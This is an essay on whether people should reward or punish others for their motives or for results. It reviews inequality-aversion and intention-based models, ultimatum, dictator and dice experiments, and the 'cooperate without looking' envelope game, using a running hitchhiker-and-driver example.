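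Her judgement also depends on what she thinks he expected her to do, since an offer he knew she would refuse would bring her nothing. This makes the model hard to use for prediction, because the same two people may be kind or nasty to each other depending on which they expect. The kindness scores also have no monetary unit, so they matter less as the stakes grow. Yet Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in Indonesia where people could earn the equivalent of three months' income, and responders refused only slightly less often than they did for small sums. A later model by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger avoids this problem by measuring kindness in money.

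In David Levine's 1998 model, people respond to what the other person is like. Everyone has a trait that runs from −1, for extreme spite, to 1, for extreme altruism. If the responder's trait is *a* and the proposer's is *b*, each dollar he gets is worth

(*a* + *λb*) / (1 + *λ*)

dollars to her, where *λ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much his character matters to her. Suppose *a* is 0 and *λ* is 1. Each of his dollars is then worth *b*/2 to her, and accepting $2 while he keeps $8 is worth 2 + 4*b*. She refuses if she thinks *b* is below −0.5. She can't observe his trait directly, so she has to infer it from his offer.

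The hitchhiker example shows how the last two models differ. Suppose a rescue costs any driver $10. If a driver expects to be paid $20, leaving the traveller behind would be worse for both of them, so Rabin's formula excludes that option and gives the rescue a kindness score of zero. If he expects nothing, leaving her would have saved him $10, and the rescue scores 0.5. A kind driver and a selfish one therefore both score zero if they both expect $20. In Levine's model, unlike Rabin's, the traveller cares about the characters of the people she meets, so if she could tell the two drivers apart, she would have a reason to reward the kind one for what he would have done without the money.

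The models also differ on how people respond to someone who cooperates because he has no choice. Suppose mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player $3, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets $5 and leaves him with nothing. If one player cannot cheat, his cooperation counts as neutral in Rabin's model, so the other player cheats him, much as a functional agent defects against a rock marked "cooperate". A player who dislikes inequality enough (*β* above 0.4) cooperates anyway. In Levine's model, his forced move reveals nothing about him, so the other player's choice depends on what she already believed about him.

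### Changing what else the proposer could have offered

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether intentions matter by holding an offer constant and changing the alternative to it. In each of four small ultimatum games, the proposer could keep 8 out of 10 and offer 2. His only other option was an equal split in one game, keeping 2 and offering 8 in a second, and keeping all 10 in a third. In the fourth, the alternative was also to keep 8 and offer 2, so he had no real choice.

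If responders cared only about the final amounts, they would refuse the 8/2 offer equally often in all four games. The table gives Rabin's kindness score for the offer, assuming the proposer expected the responder to accept either option. It also gives what the responder might infer from the offer about the proposer's character.

| The proposer's alternative | Rabin's score for offering 8/2 | What the offer suggests about him |
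|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −0.5 | He prefers an extra 3 for himself to an equal split |
| 2/8 | −0.5 | He won't give up 6 so that she can have more than he does |
| 8/2 | 0 | Nothing |
| 10/0 | +0.5 | He gave up 2, from generosity or for fear of a refusal |

Falk and colleagues found that responders refused the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. According to Fehr and Schmidt, responders refused an 8/2 split significantly less often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was 5/5. This rules out any model in which people care only about how much money each person ends up with, including Fehr and Schmidt's own.

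The result doesn't fit Rabin's formula perfectly either, since the offer scores −0.5 in both of those games. Measuring kindness in money makes the fit worse, because the offer is 1.5 below the fair amount when the alternative is 5/5 and 3 below it when the alternative is 2/8, so responders should have resented it more in the second case. A model that Falk and Fischbacher published in 1999 fits better. It combines dislike of inequality with intentions, and gives more weight to a gap that the other person could have reduced. A proposer who can choose only between 8/2 and 2/8 can reverse the gap but can't reduce it.

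Levine's model can also explain the difference, because a proposer who passes up an equal split gives stronger evidence of spite than one who declines to take the smaller share. To test his model against the intention-based ones, an experimenter would need responders who already knew the proposer's character. In Levine's model, such a responder learns nothing about the proposer from the offer, so the other offers the proposer could have made should no longer affect her reply.

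Inequality still matters to some people when nobody intended it. *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* describes an ultimatum game in which some offers were worse because the coins were less desirable. People refused these offers more often when a person made them than when a computer did. But some people also refused the computer's offers, which revealed nothing about anyone's intentions or character.

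### When the result is an accident

In an ordinary ultimatum game, the responder receives the offer the proposer meant to make. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues used dice to separate intentions from results in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (2009). One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. If she chose the selfish die, a roll of 1 to 4 gave her all the money, a 5 split it equally and a 6 gave it all to the other player. One of the other dice made an equal split most likely and the other made a generous result most likely, but any die could produce any of the three results.

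The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. Both players knew that the experimenters would carry out his decision in only one game in ten. The experimenters set the odds this low so that he would see a fair or generous choice of die as sincere rather than as an attempt to earn a reward.

The experiment had 180 participants, with 30 pairs playing the dice game and 60 pairs in two comparison groups. Before learning what the roller had done, each of the 30 responders chose a reply to each of the nine combinations of die and result, which in decision theory is called a policy. Eleven responded only to the result, none only to the die, and 14 to both, while five added $9 in every case.

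On average, responders gave the roller $4.29 less after a selfish result than after an equal split, and $2.54 more after a generous one. Choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost the roller only $1.47, and choosing the generous die made no significant difference. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because 28 of the 30 responders referred to a die's most likely result when explaining which die they expected the roller to choose. Even the 14 who took the die into account responded more strongly to the result than to the die.

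Some of this could be an attempt to even out the money. In one comparison group, the roller had to use a single die that made all three results equally likely, so she had no control over the division. Responders still gave her $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an equal split, and $2.53 more after a generous one. Evening out the money can therefore account for the whole response to generous results, but only about half of the response to selfish ones. Cushman and colleagues attribute the other $2.12 to people holding someone responsible for a bad result if she had some influence over it, even if she was trying for a different one.

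Gago (2020), in *Reciprocity and Uncertainty*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 186 participants in Madrid, half of them responders. A dictator divided 100 points, worth €20. In one treatment, the dictator chose between an equal split and an unkind lottery, which had a five-in-six chance of an 80–20 split in the dictator's favour and otherwise gave an equal split. In another, the dictator chose between a certain 80–20 split and a kind lottery, which had a five-in-six chance of an equal split and otherwise gave 80–20. Responders could add or take away up to 48 points, and every three points cost them one of their own. They also responded to splits that a computer had chosen at random, which showed how they reacted when nobody was responsible.

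| The dictator's choice | Result | Average points added or taken away | Average when chance alone produced that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkind lottery | 80–20 | −7.97 | −3.32 |
| Unkind lottery | 50–50 | −4.68 | −0.10 |
| Kind lottery | 80–20 | −3.29 | −3.32 |

Dictators who chose the unkind lottery lost about 4.6 points more than they would have if the split had been set at random, whether or not the lottery turned out in their favour. Dictators who chose the kind lottery and were unlucky lost no more than they would have with a random split. Gago concludes that people punish intentions and separately take money from anyone who is ahead. Earlier experimenters who found that people punish bad luck may have observed only the second response. Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman, for instance, found that people punished the same act more harshly when it had a worse result, but they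 did not compare this with punishment after random splits.

That can't fully explain Cushman's result, because the dice experiment did have such a comparison and the extra $2.12 remained. The experiments also differ in other ways. Punishment was free in Cushman's experiment but cost money in Gago's, and people may be less willing to pay to punish an accident. A selfish result also left Cushman's responders with nothing, while Gago's responders still had 20 points.

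The alternatives may matter too. When Gago's kind lottery produced an 80–20 split, the responder got what she would have got from the dictator's only other choice, so she had no reason to wish that the dictator had chosen differently. In Cushman's experiment, a responder who got nothing from the fair die could wish that the roller had chosen the generous one. Neither experiment varied the cost of punishment, the size of the loss and the available alternatives separately, so they don't show which of these explains the disagreement.

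In both experiments, people punished bad intentions. The evidence that they reward good ones is weaker. In Cushman's game, players earned nothing extra for choosing the generous die. Gago found no rewards either, but the kindest option in that experiment was an equal split, which responders may have thought they were owed anyway. Gago reports that Gary Charness and David Levine did find that people reward good intentions in a gift exchange game where luck affects the result.

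### Delegating a selfish choice or avoiding the facts

People can also make their intentions harder to judge. In *Virtue Preferences*, Konow (2022) writes that people can sometimes avoid being held accountable by delegating a decision or remaining wilfully ignorant of its effects. Konow gives the example of companies that pay consultants to dismiss employees, although they could do it themselves and save the fee. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, lenders stopped documenting loan applicants' incomes.

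Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied delegation in a dictator game. As Gago describes it, a dictator could choose a fair division or pass the decision to someone else, who might choose an unfair one. Responders didn't punish the dictator for delegating if the resulting division was fair, whether a person or a random device had made the decision.

Gago's dictators, however, lost points for choosing the unkind lottery even when it produced an equal split. That lottery had a five-in-six chance of an unfair split, and the dictators could have chosen an equal split for certain. Gago suggests that delegation is more ambiguous about the dictator's intentions. When a dictator passes the decision to another person, the responder doesn't know how likely an unfair division is. In the version with the random device, dictators could also have chosen an unfair division directly, so delegating looked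 like a middle option.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang found that dictators in dictator games choose the selfish option more often when the recipient can't directly observe their choice. They attributed this to a wish not to look unfair, to others or to themselves. But concealment doesn't always work. Tim Friehe and Verena Utikal found that people punish others for hiding their intentions. Deciding by committee may protect dictators from blame less than delegating does. When a group of dictators voted on a division, responders held each one responsible for their own vote, whatever the group decided.

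Konow proposes that people base rewards and punishments on both the act and the motivation it reveals. Suppose one dictator gives a stranger $8 when he can only give or keep the money, and another gives $8 when he could also have taken money from the stranger. Dictators tend to give less when taking is possible, so the second gift suggests a more generous person. Konow predicts that an outsider who can divide a further sum between dictator and recipient will treat the second dictator better, and the results of his own experiment were consistent with the theory. His theory is close to Levine's model, except that in Konow's, people reward a dictator's good character only once he acts on it.

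Delegation and ignorance might therefore reduce blame because they make it harder to infer a person's motive from an act. An employer who hires a consultant before dismissing staff might want to avoid blame for the dismissals, or might want expert advice. Employees who can't tell what his motive was may blame him less, even if they would punish him if they were sure he was trying to avoid blame.

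### What people do and what they should do

People might not defend the way they respond in these experiments. In Harvard University's *What really matters*, Cushman asks whether it might be fairer to focus on intent. He gives the example of two drivers distracted by their phones, one of whom damages property while the other hits a person. The law usually treats the second driver much more harshly, although the outcomes differed only by chance. He also suggests that punishing accidents may be useful because it teaches other people when to be careful. If so, it might make sense to punish the unlucky driver more, even though neither driver was worse.

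The best response may also depend on its purpose. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a version of the dice game in which some responders could reward or punish the roller, while others could choose whether to play with her again. The researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both the result and the choice of die, but that decisions to stay or leave would depend only on the choice of die. Someone's intentions probably predict her future behaviour better than an accident does. A traveller choosing a regular driver therefore has a reason to consider motives, even if her choice doesn't influence how drivers behave.

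A common response may also fail to change anyone's behaviour. In Gago's experiment, the unkind lottery gave the dictator 75 points on average, compared with 50 for the equal split. Punishments reduced the lottery's average to about 67.6 points, so a dictator who cared only about money and foresaw the punishments exactly would still choose the lottery. Across the treatments, dictators chose the kind option only 29% of the time. Responders expressed disapproval by punishing, and may have found it satisfying, but to remove the lottery's advantage they would have had to take away about 25 points on average, more than three times as much as they did.

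The same applies to leniency. If employees blame an employer less for dismissals that a consultant carries out, employers who foresee this have a reason to hire consultants. The experiments can measure how much blame people shift in such cases, but whether people should shift blame depends partly on how employers act when they expect it.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, as in Schwarz's appeal to pride, it can be rational for a responder to refuse $2. But the model takes her dislike of inequality as given, so it can't be used to judge whether that is a good attitude to have, or whether a person without it should learn to act as she does.

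## Whether to favour good motives and penalise bad ones

A traveller who gets the same ride from a kind driver and a selfish one may have practical reasons to treat them differently. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. People's motives predict how they will act in situations they have not yet met.
2. Rewards and penalties change which motives people have or cultivate.
3. People can read one another's motives accurately enough to act on them.

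A passenger choosing a regular driver only needs to recognise the motives that predict how drivers will behave. Her rewards need to change those motives only if she hopes to make drivers kinder.

### The envelope game

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) tried to explain why people trust those who help without working out what they would have to give up. For example, we are impressed when a colleague agrees at once to proofread a paper, but suspicious if they first ask how many pages it has.

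In each round of their game, a helper receives an envelope containing the amount he would gain by letting his partner down. The gain is usually low and occasionally high. He decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to help. His partner sees both decisions, then ends or continues the relationship. If she continues, there may be another round.

This example uses invented figures. A driver regularly takes the same traveller across the desert. After each trip there is an 80% chance of another, and a completed trip is worth $10 to each of them. Before they set out, he receives a sealed message from someone who will pay him to abandon her halfway. The offer is $20 nine times in ten and $200 otherwise. Being abandoned costs her $200. The table shows each person's expected total over the whole relationship, with the driver's first.

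| The driver's policy | She leaves him if he reads a message or abandons her | She leaves him only if he abandons her |
|---|---|---|
| Never reads, never abandons her | $50, $50 | $50, $50 |
| Reads, never abandons her | $10, $10 | $50, $50 |
| Reads, abandons her only for $200 | $29, −$11 | $104, −$39 |
| Always abandons her | $38, −$200 | $38, −$200 |

If she objects only to being abandoned, he does best by reading every message and waiting for the $200. He makes $104 on average and she loses $39. If she leaves any driver who reads, he does best by keeping the messages sealed, because that earns him $50 and nothing else earns him more than $38.

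More generally, let *a* be the helper's gain from helping once and *w* the chance of another round. Letting his partner down gains him *c*<sub>low</sub> with probability *p* and *c*<sub>high</sub> otherwise. Helping without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing policy alone, if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c*<sub>low</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>high</sub>

The left side is what he expects from helping in every round, here $50. The right side is the average temptation, here $38. A helper who looks must also resist the highest temptation, so he stays loyal only if *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *c*<sub>high</sub>. The driver's $50 is far below his highest temptation of $200, so he would not stay loyal if he looked. Keeping the messages sealed makes him reliable because he then weighs his future with her against the average offer instead of the largest.

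Whether she needs to care if he looks depends on the numbers. If the largest offer were $45, he would turn it down to keep her as a customer, so his reading it wouldn't hurt her. Hoffman and colleagues think this is why people don't mind a business partner who weighs the costs, as long as the partnership is worth more than any single chance to cheat. If being abandoned cost her only $50, a driver who read the messages would still be worth an average of $4 a trip to her. If the $200 offer came one time in five, the average temptation would be $56, and even a driver who never looked would abandon her.

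The game always has another equilibrium, in which the helper always lets his partner down and she always leaves. The payoffs don't guarantee that two people will find the better equilibrium. In computer simulations where successful policies spread through a population, helping without looking emerged, but from some starting points trust never developed.

### Why not looking is hard to fake

The driver in the example cares only about money, and he keeps the messages sealed because the traveller would otherwise leave him. She cares whether he would act the same way whatever that day's offer was, and his restraint shows that he would. It doesn't show that he is fond of her.

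He can't profit from the $200 offer without reading it, so if she can see whether he reads, he can't fake ignorance and still take the best offers. Hoffman and colleagues think people can often see this, because someone weighing the downsides hesitates or asks questions. They contrast their theory with one in which love binds people to their partners. Critics of that theory object that a person could love today and leave tomorrow. The envelope game requires only that nobody can look while appearing not to.

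This may hold even between strangers who meet once. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) models a partner who sees whether the helper has looked and then decides whether to deal with him. Suppose a completed trip is again worth $10 to each side. The rival offer is worth nothing on most days and $50 on the others, and being abandoned costs the traveller $190. If the offer is worth nothing on at least 95% of days, she accepts even a driver who reads the message. If it is worth nothing on fewer than 80%, she refuses everyone, because even a driver who hasn't read the message would do better on average by abandoning her. Between those figures, she accepts only a driver who leaves the message sealed. She has most reason to insist on this if the days that tempt him most are also the days when being abandoned would hurt her most.

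The helper in this model has only one chance to look. A real driver could open the message after she got in the car, and then she would have learned very little from his earlier restraint.

### Whether motives predict behaviour

Someone who helps for personal ends may stop helping when there is an easier way to achieve them. Scientific American's *Is "bad altruism" better than no altruism?* gives the example of a commuter who gives money to a homeless person only because she feels uncomfortable. Crossing the street would relieve her discomfort just as well. In an experiment from the 1970s, students walked further away from a donation booth when someone was there to ask for help, and further still when that person was disabled.

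*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) tested the idea behind the envelope game with small sums of money. Players could spend part of 10 pence to help a stranger whom someone had cheated, and could first check how much helping would cost. Each then received money from another player, which the experimenters tripled, and decided how much to return. Helpers who hadn't checked the cost returned 48.7% on average, and those who had checked returned 43.5%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but returns varied by about 20 percentage points within each group, so whether a helper checked is a weak guide to how much that person will return.

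Past acts also predict behaviour, without any theory of motives. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser, 2022) reports that people who cooperate in one laboratory game tend to cooperate in others. But a person with a good record may have built it when they gave up little by cooperating. In *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, Burton-Chellew and West (2012) found that game-show contestants cooperated less as the prize grew. Knowing a person's motives should therefore help most when the temptation is much larger than any they have faced before, though experiments with 10 pence can't test this.

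### Whether rewards change motives

The evidence for this premise is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues found in simulations that not looking spreads when partners reward it, but they assumed that people copy whatever succeeds or learn it from experience.

Arai et al. (2022) studied 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Those who thought that others had many chances to find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This fits the idea that people become more cooperative where an unpleasant partner is easy to replace, but people who are already cooperative might also see more possible partners around them. Arai et al. also gave some participants a cue that partners could switch. These participants noticed the cue, but their willingness to reciprocate and punish followed what they believed about their own society. If incentives do shape these habits, they may take years.

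People quickly change how they present themselves. Engeler and Raihani found that 78% of players checked the cost of helping when nobody would know, and 69% did when their partner could see. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues had already found the same pattern in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). People looked less calculating when they had an audience, but that doesn't mean they became kinder.

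### Whether people can read motives

Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, offered people a choice between 20 cents each for themselves and a stranger, and 30 cents for themselves and 10 for the stranger. At first, some knew only that one option was fair and the other favoured them, but they could ask for the exact amounts. Observers predicted that 74% of those who asked would choose selfishly. In fact 51% did, and those who asked were no more selfish than people who were given the amounts without asking. About nine in ten people asked, so observers could learn almost nothing about someone from the fact that they had asked.

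In the experiment by Engeler and Raihani, observers made the opposite mistake and almost ignored the same cue. Helpers who didn't check were somewhat more trustworthy than those who did, but observers sent them 63.4% of their money and the others 60.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger among observers who had understood the rules best.

Rossetti and colleagues conclude that people judge cooperativeness fairly accurately from past behaviour and from the situation, but less accurately from sex and attractiveness, because they expect more cooperation from women and from attractive people than the evidence supports. People judge better after meeting someone. In one experiment that Rossetti and colleagues describe, people accurately predicted a stranger's choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma after a brief conversation, even if they hadn't discussed the game.

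An observer also needs to know what someone is calculating. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* found that players who looked more at the other person's payoffs cooperated more. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar distinction for politicians, who should count the deaths a war would cause but not the votes it would win them. A traveller might lose trust in a driver who asks how much money she has, but she shouldn't lose trust in one who asks how ill she is.

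### Pretence, mistakes and lost help

If travellers reward good motives, drivers have a reason to fake them. The experiment with hidden and visible checking gives a rough idea of how common this is. The share of players who didn't check the cost rose from 22% in private to 31% when their partner could see. Assuming nobody checked only because they were being watched, about three in ten of the players who appeared uncalculating were faking it.

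This need not matter for help that people have already given. A man who donates $1,000 to see his name on a list of "gold donors" helps the charity as much as someone who gives the same amount anonymously. Pretence does harm when someone later relies on it in a situation where the pretender no longer benefits from keeping it up.

Rewarding a sign of good motives can also make that sign unreliable. Suppose travellers pay an extra $10 to drivers who offer a lift before mentioning money. While few travellers do this, a selfish driver who keeps quiet about money risks working for nothing, so mostly kind drivers keep quiet. Once every traveller does it, selfish drivers can keep quiet without that risk, so they do, and travellers pay the extra $10 to kind and selfish drivers alike.

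Mistakes are a greater problem for penalties than for rewards. If observers had fined everyone who asked for the exact amounts in Capraro and Kuilder's experiment, about half of the fines would have fallen on people who then shared equally. Penalising calculation could also discourage useful thought. In *Cooperation, considered* (2015), Yoeli suggests that bans on selling organs let voters and politicians show that they hold certain things sacred, while people who need a kidney suffer as a result.

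Penalising people who help for pay can mean losing their help. Suppose a rescue costs a driver $10 and he will stop only if the traveller covers that cost, which leaves him no profit. He drives past if she disapproves of his motive and will pay only $8. If 60% of drivers are like him and three cars will pass, her risk of being left behind is 22%, the same as for a traveller without money. If she values her life at $1,000,000, she takes on an average loss of $216,000 to save $2.

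She could avoid this risk by covering every driver's costs and still paying kind drivers more. A driver who needs his costs covered may not be selfish, since he may want to help but be unable to afford the fuel. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, an online post, argues that people should generally cover the costs of those who help them and pay something extra. It makes an exception for helpers who would rather not be paid, such as a grandmother who has cooked a meal.

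### Judging the decision or the result

*Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should give praise and blame according to what will lead people to act better.

Tomasik thinks judging by outcomes works well for small acts that people repeat often. For example, Mariko, who belongs to a fishing family, kills each fish by destroying its brain so that it doesn't suffocate. One time in a hundred she misses, and the fish may suffer more than if she had left it alone. If a success scores 1, a miss −1 and suffocation 0, her method averages 0.98 per fish. Praising each success and blaming each miss will therefore teach her to continue, and nobody has to know what she intended.

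This doesn't work for rare decisions with enormous stakes. The Cuban Missile Crisis didn't end in nuclear war, but leaders don't deserve credit for that if they made war likely, and nobody can repeat the crisis enough times to learn from the results. Judging by outcomes is also misleading when people already know the odds. Tomasik imagines a coin toss that condemns one more chicken to a factory farm if it lands heads and spares two if it lands tails. Each toss spares half a chicken on average. Blaming someone when the coin lands heads teaches her nothing true and may discourage her from following a good policy, especially since people tend to feel losses more than gains.

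In such cases, Tomasik would judge whether a person chose the option with the best expected results, given what was known. But people may persuade themselves that whatever they wanted to do was for the best, and actual results are harder to argue with. Tomasik therefore accepts a mixture of the two standards, as employers do when they assess both effort and results.

Tomasik says that "intentions" here means aiming at the best expected results, not being pure of heart. The argument supports paying a careful driver whose engine fails through bad luck. It gives little reason to pay a kind driver more than an equally careful selfish one, because both made the same good decision. To justify paying the kind driver more, the traveller still needs to show that kindness predicts something or that rewarding kindness produces more of it.

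### Penalties that repair and prevent

When someone has done harm, *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* recommends looking for ways to repair it and prevent similar harm, but never for ways to make the wrongdoer suffer. The post takes this principle from Yudkowsky. Making the wrongdoer pay for the repair serves both aims, because it also makes the harmful act less profitable.

The post extends this to losses that people impose without asking. Suppose someone can gain $100,000 by costing a stranger $20,000, and there is no time to negotiate. The stranger might have agreed in return for the $20,000 and half of the remaining $80,000. Paying the stranger $60,000 afterwards leaves each of them $40,000 better off. This works only for losses that money can reverse, such as a car destroyed by a company's falling rocket, and not for the loss of a unique work of art.

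Enforceable damages can make motives less important. In the envelope example, the driver abandons the traveller for $200 because her future business is worth only $50 to him. If he always had to pay her the $200 she lost, he would gain nothing from the offer, and she could safely ride with a driver who read every message. If she collected less than 75% of the time, the offer would be worth more to him than her future business. She therefore has most reason to study a driver's motives when she can't count on being repaid.

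A commenter on the post objected that repair isn't enough when people rarely catch the wrongdoer. If a thief steals $100 at a time and gets caught once in ten thefts, returning the money leaves him with an average gain of $90 per theft. To remove that gain, he would have to pay $1,000 each time he was caught, which he may not have. The commenter also thought that a child who verbally abuses a classmate often needs actual punishment. Another participant replied that the principle allows penalties that hurt the offender if they are needed to prevent further harm and the aim is prevention rather than hurting the offender.

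That reply makes the principle less restrictive than it first appears, but the principle still requires choosing the gentler of two penalties that prevent the same amount of harm, and ending a penalty when it no longer prevents any.

Under this principle, a bad motive alone creates no debt. A selfish driver who takes the traveller home for $20 has done her no harm that he needs to repair. If he does harm her, his motive helps identify what will prevent more harm. Damages might deter a driver from abandoning her out of greed, but they won't stop him from falling asleep at the wheel.

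### Withholding a bonus, declining to deal and inflicting a loss

The traveller can respond to a driver's motives in ways that need different justifications. She needs little evidence about him to pay the agreed fare but no bonus, because that takes nothing he was entitled to.

A hitchhiker who declines a ride leaves the driver roughly where he would have been if they had never met. To justify declining, she only has to show that she has a better option, not that he deserves it. Suppose one driver in 20 is dangerous and she judges drivers correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 drivers, she will correctly suspect four and wrongly suspect 19. If plenty of other cars are passing, it makes sense to avoid all 23, but fining them would be indefensible because more than four-fifths of them are harmless.

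Imposing a loss therefore requires stronger evidence, and some harm to repair or prevent. It also leaves the driver worse off than no dealings at all, and by one common test that makes a demand a threat. People already seem to separate these responses, since Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) write that intentions matter more when people reject a partner than when they punish one.

Inflicting losses can also harm the person who does it. *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice* notes that punishing can deter cheats, but a punitive reputation may drive away cooperative partners. In Engeler and Raihani's experiment, observers sent about half their money to people who had punished a cheat and over 60% to people who had helped the victim, although the punishers were not significantly less trustworthy.

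Declining to ride with a driver can amount to penalising him when many people do it together. If every traveller refuses the same driver, he loses his living, which may hurt him more than a fine. They should then be as sure of their evidence as they would be before fining him. A single traveller also penalises a driver if she would be glad to ride with him but refuses in order to change his behaviour. She is then using her refusal as a punishment rather than to choose a partner, and it leaves them both worse off.

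### Three rules compared

Travellers could judge drivers only by their actions or only by their motives. They could also pay drivers for their actions and use the drivers' motives to decide whom to deal with again.

| Rule | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge acts only | Visible acts, and payments or damages that outweigh the temptation to cheat | Large temptations are rare and damages are hard to collect |
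| Judge motives only | Very accurate readings, and enough people who help without pay | Selfish helpers are needed, or kindness is easy to fake |
| Pay for acts, choose partners by motives | Several possible partners, future dealings, and readings accurate enough to improve the choice | Only one helper is available, or partners can look at the temptation in secret |

Judging people's acts and ignoring their motives works well in most emergencies and most trade. The post on justice gives the example of its writer, who works at desert festivals and carries insurance that covers being airlifted out. That insurance can pay for a rescue without anyone examining the pilot's motives. But payment alone can't protect the traveller in the envelope example. To make the driver refuse $200, she would have to raise his gain from $10 to $40 a trip, and the extra $30 is more than the $10 she gains herself.

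There is little reason to judge only motives. A passenger who did so would pay a generous driver who forgot to fill the tank and give nothing to a selfish one who got her home. The selfish driver would soon stop offering lifts or learn to sound generous.

Paying for acts and choosing partners by their motives keeps the selfish driver's help and still protects the traveller when she can't control what a driver does. It also tolerates more mistakes than judging motives alone. In the envelope example, a loyal driver is worth $10 a trip to her, and one who waits for the $200 offer costs her $11 on average. If 40% of drivers are loyal, choosing one who seems loyal is better than staying at home as long as she judges drivers correctly more than about 62% of the time. If she misjudges a loyal driver, he loses her business but can look for other passengers.

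Drivers still have an incentive to pretend under this rule, because being chosen is worth $50 to them. But a selfish driver who keeps every message sealed to get her business gives her the same service as a loyal one, as long as he can't read the messages without being seen. If only one car is passing, she can't choose between drivers. Unless the driver seems likely to harm her, his reasons for stopping shouldn't affect whether she gets in or whether she pays him.
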